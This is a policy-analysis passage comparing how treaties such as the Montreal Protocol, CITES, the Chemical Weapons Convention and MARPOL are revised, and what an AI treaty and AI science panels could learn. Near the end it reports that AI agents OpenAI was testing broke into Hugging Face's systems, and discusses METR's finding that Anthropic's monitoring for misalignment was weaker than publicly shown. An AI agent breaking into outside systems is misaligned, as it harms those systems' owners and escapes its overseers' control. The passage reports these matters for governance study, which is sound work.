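Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced the more damaging CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners. Under the old schedule, developing countries could increase their use of HCFCs until 2015 and did not have to cut it until they stopped completely in 2040. In September 2007 the parties agreed in Montreal on a much stricter schedule, set out in UNEP's *Decision XIX/6*. The table compares the two schedules for developing countries, using figures from the industry body EFCTC.

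| | Old schedule | 2007 adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2015 level | Average of 2009 and 2010 |
| Freeze at the baseline | 2016 | 2013 |
| Cuts before 2040 | None | 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025, 97.5% by 2030 |
| Complete phase-out | 2040 | 2040 |

Developed countries also had to cut their HCFC use by 75% by 2010, instead of 65%. In its *Montreal Adjustment*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it expected the new schedule to reduce developing countries' HCFC emissions by 58%.

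The adjustment took effect on 14 May 2008. The revision took about fourteen months, including the six months for which proposals had to circulate. No parliament had to ratify it, although it committed more than a hundred developing countries to large cuts decades earlier than they had planned.

However, the countries had much longer than fourteen months to prepare. The first stricter limit on developed countries applied in 2010, and the freeze for developing countries began in 2013, more than four years after the adjustment became binding. The long notice probably made consensus much easier. A cut in an AI compute threshold would be almost useless if it applied only after four years, so a COP would need governments to accept both a fast decision and a short notice period.

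The parties also chose baseline years that were still in the future, so a country could increase its allowance by producing more HCFCs in 2009 and 2010. An AI treaty that based each developer's limit on its future computing use would create the same incentive.

Adjustments can also loosen rules. In 2018 the parties adopted one that permitted a few continued uses of HCFCs, such as maintaining existing fire-protection equipment. UNEP's record of the decision cites the same paragraph of Article 2 that the parties used for the 2007 cuts. An AI conference would need this option if a threshold proved too strict.

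### Why hydrofluorocarbons needed an amendment

Article 2(9) applies only to chemicals already on the protocol's lists. Many companies replaced HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which barely affect the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Since HFCs were not on the lists, the parties had to add them by amendment.

Micronesia and Mauritius proposed controls on HFCs in 2009. The parties adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019, nearly ten years after the first proposal. Even then it bound only the countries that had ratified it. It took effect for China in September 2021 and for the United States in January 2023. Now that HFCs are listed, the parties can change the limits on them by adjustment.

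For AI, lowering a threshold on training compute from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations would be like the HCFC decision. If developers began to give models dangerous abilities by using more computation after training, a treaty that listed only training compute would need an amendment like Kigali. Drafters could reduce this risk by listing several quantities from the start, including computation used to run models, and setting some limits too high to affect anyone. Later conferences could then tighten those limits by adjustment. Governments would see the purpose of such a clause, and some would refuse to sign the treaty.

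### Endangered species: a fast vote with an opt-out

CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, has the fastest revision procedure of those compared here. Its Appendix I lists species in which commercial trade is largely banned, and Appendix II lists those whose trade needs permits. Under Article XV of the *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora* (1973), a government must submit a proposed change to either list at least 150 days before a conference. Two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt the change, and it takes effect 90 days after the conference ends.

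Governments had until 27 June 2025 to submit proposals for the latest CITES conference, according to CITES's *Amendments of Appendices I and II of the Convention* (2025). The conference ended in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, on 5 December, and most of the changes took effect on 5 March 2026, just over eight months after the proposal deadline. IISD's *CITES Marks 50th Anniversary, Grants Protection to 77 New Species* reports that the parties voted 46 times and added 77 species. Voting is normal at CITES, unlike at the climate and tobacco COPs.

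The conference meets only about every three years, though. A government that discovered a threat to a species would wait eighteen months on average for the next deadline, which brings the total to more than two years. Between conferences, the convention allows changes by post, with 60 days for comments, 30 for objections and 90 before the change takes effect, or about six months plus the secretariat's working time. If any party objects, the others have 60 days to vote by post, and if fewer than half of all parties vote, the proposal goes to the next conference. An AI treaty could use a similar procedure online, with shorter periods.

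Voting is easy under CITES partly because a government that loses can opt out. Any party may enter a reservation during the 90 days, and the others then treat it as a non-party for trade in that species. The reservation has limited use because Article X lets parties demand comparable documents when they trade with non-parties, so an exporter in the reserving country may still need paperwork to sell to most of the world.

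The parties are more cautious when a species is commercially important. SeafoodSource's *CITES adds broad protections for sharks* reports that they refused proposals covering eels and sea cucumbers. They listed several other species, including the school shark, but delayed when the listings take effect by 18 months, until June 2027, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *CITES CoP20 Amendments to Appendices I and II* (2026).

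### Nerve agents: what one objection cost

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all chemical weapons and lists the most dangerous chemicals in schedules, which determine what governments must declare and inspectors must check. The convention took effect in 1997, and its schedules had not changed by March 2018, when someone poisoned a former Russian spy, Sergei Skripal, and his daughter in England. The poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union that was not in the schedules.

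According to Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, several governments called for a change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules in April 2018, but apparently did not realise that a party had to request it formally. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made a formal request on 16 October. The convention's 41-member Executive Council approved their proposal on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it.

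The change would have become final if no party had objected within 90 days. Russia objected on 9 April, a few days before the deadline, so the proposal had to wait for the full conference in November. The council had meanwhile voted down Russia's own proposals. The parties adopted the joint proposal together with a revised version of Russia's. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* says that Russia changed its position once the others had accepted its alternative.

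The new entries bound every party from 7 June 2020, 180 days after the official notice, according to the *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) from the OPCW, which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The revision took almost twenty months, and Russia's objection probably accounted for about eight of them.

This procedure is a good model for an AI treaty in one respect. A party can delay a change and bargain over it, but cannot block the change or exempt itself by objecting. Under the climate COP's consensus rule, Russia could have blocked the proposal.

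The case also shows how quickly a list can become incomplete. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself listed. The weapon was still illegal because the convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is in a schedule. An AI treaty could combine a general ban on releasing models capable of catastrophic harm with a narrower list of abilities that every developer must test for. A developer could not then defend a dangerous model on the grounds that its particular ability was not listed.

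### Shipping: when the parties will not use the procedure

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, relies on tacit acceptance. Under MARPOL, its main treaty on pollution from ships, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt a change to a technical annex. Governments then have at least ten months to object. The change fails only if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months later. An objecting party is not bound, but other parties must not treat its ships more favourably than their own, so those ships may still face the new rule in foreign ports.

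Rules have taken effect under this procedure despite opposition from large countries. In July 2011 the IMO's environment committee voted 49 to 5 for energy-efficiency rules for new ships, with China, Brazil and Saudi Arabia among the opponents. The rules took effect in January 2013. The process took about two years, including the six months for which the text had to circulate before the vote. The committee eased the impact by letting governments postpone the main requirement for their own ships by up to four years.

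In April 2025, the IMO committee voted 63 to 16 to approve the more ambitious Net-Zero Framework, which would set a standard for marine fuels and charge ships that missed it. A formal vote to adopt the framework was due in October 2025, and it would have taken effect in March 2027. Before the October vote, the United States threatened countries that supported the framework with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. Saudi Arabia then proposed adjourning the meeting for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49.

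The framework's supporters seemed to recover in 2026. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reported in September that the framework had survived another round of negotiations largely intact. But according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026), a working group failed to agree on a text before the committee met in London on 30 November. Several delegations had also argued that MARPOL's annex on air pollution could not cover mandatory payments. The IMO gave the day reserved for the adoption vote to the regular committee.

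Governments never held the vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that on 4 December they agreed only to an outline for a new text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. The rules would take effect in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030. If governments keep to this timetable, the revision will take at least 44 months, compared with the 23 they originally planned.

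The new outline is also weaker. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the outline replaces two levels of emission targets with one, which would split into two at an unspecified later date. Companies that missed their targets could invest in green shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a fund for developing countries. Tonga complained that the outline was "simply delaying the major fights til the next session".

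According to Carbon Brief, most parties still supported the original framework, including China, Brazil and the European Union. Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's Secretary-General, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a vote could make it harder to agree on guidelines, verification and certification afterwards. He may be right, but the same argument would apply to almost any divisive vote. IMO members could legally have outvoted the objectors, so the consensus rule cannot explain this stall. The more likely causes are the objectors' interests and the threats the United States made to protect its own interests.

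The table compares the completed cases. The last column uses METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Case | Revision time | Can a party opt out? | Growth in AI time horizons over that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITES listings, 2025–26 | 8 months | Yes | About 5 times |
| Montreal's HCFC adjustment, 2007–08 | 14 months | No | About 15 times |
| Novichok agents, 2018–20 | 20 months | No | About 45 times |
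| Ship efficiency rules, 2011–13 | About 24 months | Yes, but foreign ports may still apply the rule | About 100 times |

All four are far quicker than the Kyoto Protocol or the Doha Amendment, but they are still slow for AI. Much of the delay comes from fixed notice periods that drafters could shorten.

### What made fast revision possible, and what AI has

The ozone parties had several advantages besides their voting rule, including that each adjustment covered a short list of chemicals that customs officers could identify and weigh. Governments therefore knew exactly what they were accepting. Inspectors can also count training compute, but they can't count dangerous capabilities, so an adjustment rule would suit a compute threshold better than a list of capabilities.

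There were also few producers. Methyl bromide is a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, and the members of one industry panel made or imported all that was used in the United States, according to their law firm, Wiley Rein & Fielding (2006). Frontier AI also has few developers, which makes compliance easier to check. But a small industry can also organise opposition easily, and most of the leading AI developers are in two powerful countries.

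The Montreal Protocol on ozone discouraged countries from staying out by barring its parties from trading the controlled chemicals with non-parties. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on exporting advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. This could put strong pressure on a country that has to import them, but it would be a weaker threat against the United States or China. Finished models can also cross borders as computer files. Supporters of a treaty who list trade among its strengths tend to overlook that trade threats can also be used against new rules, as the United States did to stop one in the shipping talks.

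The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' extra costs of switching chemicals. FacilitiesNet's *MOP-19 Sets Accelerated Phaseout for HCFCs* reports that the parties agreed to replenish the fund so that these countries could meet the faster schedule set in 2007. An AI treaty could offer poorer countries safe models or computing power in exchange for their support. This might win a vote, but it would do little to compensate the companies and governments that had to stop a frontier training run, because they would give up far more.

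Finally, manufacturers could replace HCFCs with other refrigerants, and some expected to profit from the change. Methyl bromide was harder to phase out because it lacked good substitutes. The parties agreed in 1997 to end its use in developed countries by 2005, but allowed exemptions for "critical uses". The United States asked for about 10,000 tonnes for 16 uses, according to the US court ruling *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Randolph, 2006). The parties deadlocked over the exemptions in November 2003 and had to hold an extraordinary meeting the following March, where they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes.

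Methyl bromide was subject to the same treaty, voting rule, trade measures and fund as the other chemicals, and it had few producers. The lack of substitutes therefore seems the best explanation for the difference. The shipping talks fit this pattern, since, according to Gao, biofuels supplied only 1.2% of the marine fuel that ships reported using in 2025.

This is bad news for an AI treaty. A developer told not to train a more capable model has no equally profitable product to sell instead, because its customers pay for capability. The prospects are better for restricting dangerous abilities that developers can separate from useful ones. A company might remove detailed knowledge of pathogens from a model and lose very few customers. Removing hacking ability without losing customers would be harder, because hacking draws on the skills that make a model good at programming.

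### When a national court will not enforce the change

Even if an adjustment binds a government internationally, its own courts may not enforce it. The best-known ruling on this problem arose from the methyl bromide exemptions. The parties authorised 7,659 tonnes of new American production and imports for 2005, with the remaining critical uses to be met from existing stocks. They also agreed that governments should take those stocks into account. The EPA allowed the full 7,659 tonnes without subtracting existing stocks, although the stockpile seems to have been at least as large as the whole year's allocation. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued.

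The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the claim in August 2006. Judge Randolph held that the parties' decisions "are not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act". If they were, he reasoned, Congress would either have handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. He imagined a fuel-saving treaty with Germany and France whose parties later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and wrote that nobody would think the agreement had changed American law. In the court's view, governments had to enforce such decisions through negotiation.

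A similar ruling could seriously weaken an AI treaty. If its parties lowered a compute threshold and the American regulator did nothing, nobody could enforce the new threshold in court against an American developer.

However, the court did not have to decide whether it would enforce adjustments under Article 2(9), which the Clean Air Act includes in its definition of the protocol, because both sides agreed that the disputed exemptions were ordinary decisions. John Knox, commenting on Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), pointed out that the protocol makes adjustments "binding on all Parties", which makes it hard to dismiss them as political promises. But he noted that the court's constitutional concerns would apply to them too.

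In that post, a former lawyer for the US delegation to the ozone talks criticised the court for assuming that a decision must be either enforceable in domestic courts or merely political. A decision can bind the United States under international law even if no American judge will enforce it, and other governments could still complain of a breach or take countermeasures. Cotter (2008) argued that the ruling violated the constitutional separation of powers.

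The most practical answer is a national law that gives effect to later treaty changes, as the United States already has for CITES. On 13 January 2026, less than six weeks after the Samarkand conference ended, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service told importers and exporters which newly listed species would need permits from 5 March. Congress did not have to vote on the whale shark or the Chilean palm, because the Endangered Species Act prohibits trade that violates the convention. A similar law for AI could require a regulator to apply each new threshold within 60 days. If Congress set clear limits on how far the threshold could move, judges would have less reason to see the law as an unlimited transfer of power.

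Congress might not accept treaty changes that bind the United States without fresh ratification. After the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the 1997 phase-out of methyl bromide, Congress told the EPA to follow the treaty's schedule, but to be no stricter than the version in effect on 21 October 1998. If the parties had later tightened the schedule by adjustment, the United States would have been bound internationally, but the EPA would have had no power under that provision to impose the tighter schedule.

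## How scientific findings reach treaty bodies and how long they take

A treaty body that can change a rule within a year still needs evidence for the change, and governments that dislike the change will often start by disputing the evidence. The climate COP gets its evidence mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. The IPCC is the usual model for proposed AI science panels, but it is very slow.

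### From a paper to a national climate plan

The IPCC does no research of its own. In each cycle, several hundred scientists assess the published literature and write three reports, on physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to cut emissions. A synthesis report then combines them. A fact sheet from the IPCC (2024) describes how each of the three reports becomes final:

1. The authors write a first draft, and any expert who registers may comment on it.
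2. The authors revise the draft and add a short summary for policymakers. Experts and governments review both at the same time.
3. The authors write a final draft, and governments send written comments on the summary.
4. Governments meet to approve the summary line by line and to accept the full report.

The sixth assessment, published between 2021 and 2023, drew 206,478 comments. Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first and second drafts. The procedure catches mistakes and makes it hard for a government to complain later that nobody listened to its experts.

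A new finding has to meet a cut-off date to be included in an IPCC assessment. For the sixth assessment, a journal had to accept the paper about one to three months before the report's authors completed their final draft. The IPCC's 2021 report on physical science drew on more than 14,000 publications available by 31 January 2021. The table follows a paper that just met that date.

| Stage | Date | Time since the cut-off |
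|---|---|---|
| Physical science report | August 2021 | 6 months |
| Synthesis report | March 2023 | Over 2 years |
| Outcome of the first global stocktake | December 2023 | Nearly 3 years |
| Deadline for new national climate plans | February 2025 | 4 years |

A paper that just missed the cut-off would have to wait for the seventh assessment, whose physical science report is due in spring 2028 at the earliest. Negotiators can read a paper as soon as a journal publishes it, but they have to wait for a version that every government has accepted, which is much harder for an opponent to dismiss.

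The cycles have also become longer. Based on the dates in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (April 2026), the first six took 21, 46, 48, 67, 79 and 89 months from the opening session to the last report. The pandemic and an unusual number of special reports delayed the sixth, but the cycles had been getting longer well before then.

Governments control some IPCC texts more closely than others. A second IPCC fact sheet (2024) explains that they approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with scientists present to check that every change matches the evidence. They review the synthesis report section by section, and accept the long underlying reports without debating the wording. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly account of the final approval stage, describes the summaries as the IPCC's most widely circulated products and says ministers quote them in speeches. Governments therefore bargain hardest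 over the summaries. In Berlin in 2014, they removed several charts from the summary on cutting emissions because the charts grouped countries by income, but the same information stayed in the full report.

### The report on 1.5°C

When states adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, scientists had published fairly little on the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C of warming. In the accompanying decision, the COP invited the IPCC to write a special report on 1.5°C by 2018. Governments approved the report's summary in October 2018, 34 months after the request. One of its main findings was that carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot.

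The COP met in Katowice, Poland, two months later. The report went first to the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, which consists of government delegates. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 8 December 2018* (2018), small island states, the least developed countries, the European Union and many others wanted the body to "welcome" the report rather than "note" it. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed this. The United States said that the IPCC's acceptance of the report did not imply US endorsement. Meyer (2018), in *Science Group Deeply Alarmed by Efforts to Downplay IPCC Special Report*, counts the United States as the fourth country to block "welcome".

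Someone proposed welcoming "the effort of the IPCC experts" instead, but many parties rejected that, and the body reached no conclusion. A week later the COP welcomed the report's "timely completion", but not its findings.

The advisory body returned to the subject in Bonn in June 2019. Its draft conclusions, in UNFCCC's *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2019), noted the parties' "exchange of views" and expressed appreciation. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–27 June 2019* (2019) says that parties thanked the IPCC but did not have the substantive discussion of the findings that many had hoped for.

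The 45% figure entered a COP decision in Glasgow in November 2021, 37 months after the report came out, but it was not binding. The International Court of Justice did not give the 1.5°C goal more legal weight until 2025, almost seven years after the report.

The scientists took less time than the politicians, even though they assessed thousands of papers and answered tens of thousands of comments. A faster panel would have helped, but it could not have made Saudi Arabia welcome the report. Drafters of an AI treaty who copy the IPCC should probably worry as much about how governments respond to a report as about how long it takes to write.

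### Whether the seventh assessment will be ready for 2028

The Paris Agreement's global stocktake is supposed to use the best available science, and the IPCC's sixth assessment came out in time for the first one. Bill Hare of the research group Climate Analytics told Carbon Brief that IPCC authors attended the stocktake's workshops and pushed back when governments made weak arguments. The second stocktake ends at COP33 in November 2028, and governments have argued since January 2024 about whether the seventh assessment should be ready for it, according to the IPCC's *Progress with timeline of AR7* (2026).

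Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, reports that the IPCC discussed the mismatch between its assessment cycles and the five-year stocktakes as early as 2017. It considered shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update in the middle, or keeping seven-year cycles and writing special reports for the stocktakes. The group that studied these options could not agree on one.

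Governments narrowed the choice to four timetables at their October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa. The last column of the table shows how many of the three main reports would be ready for COP33.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Cutting emissions | Ready for COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | All three |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | Two |
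| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | One |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | All three |

Whichever option governments choose, only the physical science report would arrive before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. The other two reports could at best inform the political bargaining that follows. Matti Goldberg, a former climate secretariat staff member, told Carbon Brief that the reports would already be "kind of late" in 2028, because some parties would say they had no time to study them.

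*IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) lists many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries as supporters of finishing the report in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya want more time. They mainly argue that researchers in poorer countries need longer to publish work the IPCC can assess, and that small government offices cannot review several long drafts at once. India says it is concerned about the "meaningful participation" of developing countries' scientists. Saudi Arabia adds that the IPCC's job is broader than supplying the stocktake.

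The argument that a faster IPCC timetable would make it harder for some countries to participate is fair, and Kenya has less obvious reason than Saudi Arabia to fear the findings. But the least developed countries, which have the fewest researchers and the smallest government offices, want the faster timetable. Luxembourg's delegates pointed out that the proposed schedule is not rushed compared with the fifth assessment's, which predates the pandemic. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, seems right to see both "obstruction" and legitimate concerns about inclusion.

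The Addis Ababa meeting ended without a decision, the sixth failure in a row. Carbon Brief's October *Q&A* (2026) reports that governments also failed to agree on a budget, which left the IPCC facing a "serious funding crisis". They met again online in December and, early on the 4th, agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). The IPCC announced that its work could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called that announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions.

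IPCC chair Jim Skea warned in April that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. By that timeline, the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions will now probably miss the stocktake. The deadline for a decision may have some slack, since authors have been drafting throughout the dispute, though without knowing when they must finish. A work plan from the IPCC (2025) gave dates for 2025 and 2026 but marked every step from 2027 onwards "TBD".

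If the reports are late, governments can use other science, such as UNEP's annual reports on emissions. Hare fears this would also let in weaker sources. Goldberg doubts that a faster timetable would change governments' basic interests, but he expects timely reports would put governments under much more pressure.

The IPCC sets its timetable and budget by consensus, so the governments that had most to fear from its findings could delay the reports without having to dispute the findings. An AI treaty could prevent this by fixing the dates of its scientific reports in the treaty text and paying for them from a multi-year budget.

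### Montreal's panels answer questions

The Montreal Protocol uses a quicker system. Article 6 requires the parties to review the treaty's controls at least every four years, using expert assessments. One standing panel assesses the science of the ozone layer, another assesses the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, assesses substitutes and their cost. Governments do not approve the panels' conclusions line by line.

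The parties also send the panels questions between the four-yearly assessments. In November 2006, for example, they asked the technology panel for further work on measures including an earlier phase-out of HCFCs. The panel's task force delivered its report nine months later, in August 2007. The parties adopted the faster phase-out that September, and it became binding the following May.

Research from outside the panels had an effect just as quickly. In March 2007, Velders and colleagues published *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate*, which showed that the ozone treaty had already done far more to limit warming than the Kyoto Protocol's first targets would. Supporters of the faster phase-out used the paper to argue their case, and it helped to change a binding rule fourteen months after publication. Climate science has no comparable example, mainly because the climate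 COP has no similar power.

The technology panel also had a much narrower question to answer than the IPCC. It had to estimate what would happen if countries stopped using a known group of chemicals sooner. Its expert committees include people from the companies that make and use the chemicals, who know which substitutes work. Members serve as individuals and must declare their interests. A company's engineer may still exaggerate how hard a substitute is to use, but rival companies that sell the substitute have a strong incentive to correct the record.

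Independent scientists can also check what companies and governments report, because the chemicals end up in the air. In May 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that someone was apparently making the banned chemical again. They inferred this from monitoring station data, without company records. That November the parties asked their panels to investigate. Later research traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

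### Keeping the tobacco industry at a distance

The tobacco treaty is based on the opposite assumption about industry. Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their health policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The drafters had good reason to include this requirement. In 2000, a committee of experts led by Thomas Zeltner reported to the WHO that tobacco companies had spent years trying to undermine the organization, partly by secretly paying scientists and consultants who appeared independent.

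The treaty's scientific advice therefore comes mostly from the WHO and from expert groups without industry members. One of these groups, the WHO's study group on tobacco product regulation, has specialists in subjects such as toxicology and laboratory testing. A network of government and university laboratories develops the test methods.

Governments can still collect the industry's data under Article 5.3, and Article 10 requires them to make manufacturers disclose what is in their products and emissions. A company has to hand over information but has no part in deciding what the government should do with it. Critics say this arrangement also shuts out researchers with useful findings, and this complaint is now part of the dispute over e-cigarettes.

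The treaty can exclude companies because independent researchers can do most of the essential research without them. A laboratory can buy a packet of cigarettes or a vaping device and measure its emissions. Epidemiologists can follow smokers for decades without a manufacturer's permission.

### Two scientific reports on AI

The *International AI Safety Report* is the older of two international efforts to assess the science of AI. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the first full report, written by about a hundred experts, appeared in January 2025. About thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated representatives to comment on drafts, but the writers decided the final content. The report summarises evidence on what general-purpose AI can do,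 what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies.

A yearly report soon proved too slow, so two shorter "key updates" came out in October and November 2025, the first on capabilities and the second on safeguards, before the next full report in February 2026. The first full report had come out fifteen months after the Bletchley summit, and the first update followed a little over eight months later, both extremely fast by IPCC standards.

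The second body is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Under its founding resolution, the panel is to publish a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report every year and may issue shorter briefs on particular subjects. It does not cover military AI. The assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

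The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report four months later, on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas the report covers, including economics, security, human rights and child safety. The panel warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

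The release was timed for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva on 6 July. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) describes a two-day meeting of governments, technology companies, academics and civil society. That gave nearly 200 governments little time to discuss seven areas of science, let alone agree on a response.

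The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI worked faster still on its first thematic brief, which it published on 21 September 2026, about two months after the incident it covered. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allowed it. The panel warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

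The brief also said that the challenge governments face is shifting from AI models to AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. A treaty body could have used that finding. For instance, if a treaty's duties applied only to training a model, the parties might need to decide whether to extend them to a developer that ran hundreds of copies as agents.

As of early December 2026, neither the UN panel's report nor the *International AI Safety Report* goes to a treaty body that can change binding duties on AI developers. The panel reports to the General Assembly and the Global Dialogue, which lack that power, and the *International AI Safety Report* informs a series of summits that are not held under any treaty. Even the link between the panel and the Dialogue is loose. In November, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026)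 was still urging the Dialogue's new co-chairs to use the panel's work to plan their consultations and the second meeting.

The EU AI Act links scientific findings to legal duties more directly. A scientific panel can send the European Commission a formal alert about a particular model, and the Commission can then place that model under the Act's stricter duties, even if it falls below the usual compute threshold. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let experts get one dangerous model placed under international rules without first persuading the parties to change the threshold for everyone. But governments would have to trust whoever made the final decision, and the United States and China are likely to trust any new agency far less than the EU's 27 members trust the Commission.

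Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the United Nations for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says such panels depend on a "fragile equilibrium". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), he argues that governments need science attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. The UN panel has more freedom than the IPCC because no government edits its text. Its work has also had lower stakes so far, since no company has had to stop a training run because of it.

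### The evidence that companies hold

An AI panel has less access to what it studies than ozone and climate scientists had, because nobody outside a company can measure its unreleased models. Outsiders can test public models, but they usually cannot see the training data, the logs of what the company's own agents have done, or how often its monitoring failed. A panel that summarises published research, as the UN panel mostly does, depends on what companies choose to publish.

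METR's October 2026 paper, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's evidence included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

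A panel with only the public version would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably. This is a strong argument against applying the strictest form of Article 5.3 to AI, because a treaty's scientists would have missed the evidence that counted against Anthropic if they had refused all contact with the company.

METR's conclusion also matters for the speed of revision. If the risk is low only because models are not yet capable enough, the assessment will go out of date as capabilities improve. A safety finding based on strong safeguards might last longer. A treaty panel would need to record the reason for each finding so that the parties knew when to request a new assessment.

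However, METR saw the withheld examples because Anthropic let it. A company with more worrying evidence could refuse, and one that disliked a review could be less helpful the next time. An evaluator that wants to keep its access therefore has some reason to go easy on the company. METR's criticism suggests that it did not do so here, but such reviews still depend on the company's goodwill. A treaty body would also see a biased sample if only the more cautious developers volunteered.

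It would help to follow the tobacco treaty in requiring companies to disclose information while limiting their influence. AI developers would be legally required to give the panel their test results, incident logs and access to unreleased models, and to answer questions about them. Panel members could not own shares in the companies, or take jobs there for some years after leaving the panel. Company staff could explain the evidence but would not write the conclusions. The panel would also need secure facilities, because attackers could exploit details of a model's weaknesses and competitors could use details of its training.

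Finding members for an AI panel would be the hard part. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the developers, used to work for them or hope to. Montreal's technology panel solved a similar problem by including industry experts and making them declare their interests, but it could also count on competitors who wanted to sell substitutes. AI developers compete too, and one might point out flaws in another's tests, but they are more likely to agree with one another on whether the whole industry should face stricter limits.

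### Fast answers or agreed ones

The table compares how long several assessments took, counted from the request or event that prompted each one. For METR's review, the count starts with the month that Anthropic's claim applied to.

| Assessment | Prompted | Delivered | Time | Approved by governments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC sixth assessment | October 2015 | March 2023 | 89 months | Yes |
| IPCC report on 1.5°C | December 2015 | October 2018 | 34 months | Yes |
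| Montreal panel's HCFC report | November 2006 | August 2007 | 9 months | No |
| METR's review of Anthropic's claim | July 2026 | October 2026 | 3 months | No |
| UN panel's brief on the break-in | July 2026 | September 2026 | 2 months | No |

At the growth rate in METR's latest estimate, AI time horizons would increase by about 50% in two months and about 700-fold in the 34 months that the 1.5°C report took. A full IPCC-style assessment of frontier AI would therefore describe models no longer in use. This kind of assessment could still be useful for subjects that change more slowly, such as the effects of AI on employment.

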